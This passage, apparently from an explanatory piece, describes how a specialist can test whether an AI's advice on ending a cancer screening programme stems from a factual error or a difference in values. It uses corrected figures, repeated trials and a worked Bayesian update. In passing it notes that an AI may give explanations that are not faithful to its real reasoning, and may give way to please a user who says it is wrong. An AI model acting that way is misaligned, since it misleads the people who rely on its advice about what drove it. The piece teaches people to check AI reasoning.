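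The specialist can often check whether the facts are right, but she rarely knows whether the explanation is faithful. If she finds a mistake, she can test the explanation by correcting it. Suppose the true figure for overtreatment is 3. She should put that figure into a new conversation, because an AI that is told it is wrong may give way to please her. If it now advises keeping the programme, the wrong figure was probably the cause. If it still advises ending the programme because 3 cases outweigh 2 deaths, it must count each death as less than 1.5 cases of overtreatment. If it drops overtreatment and argues from cost instead, overtreatment probably didn't decide its original advice.

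One run of the test is not conclusive. Suppose she considers a mistake and a difference in values equally likely. She expects the correction to change the advice 90% of the time if the cause was a mistake, and 20% of the time if it was a difference in values. If the advice changes, the likelihood ratio is 4.5, and her probability that the cause was a mistake rises from 50% to 82%. She should repeat the test with the deaths and the overtreatment in the opposite order, since an AI that doesn't weigh the two consistently might have changed its advice anyway.

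If the test points to a difference in values, the AI's weight may still be right. Oncologists see the patients who die of cancer, but they can't identify the ones who had surgery for a harmless tumour, because surgery seems to have cured them. People invited for screening might, on reflection, choose a weight nearer to 4 than to 10.
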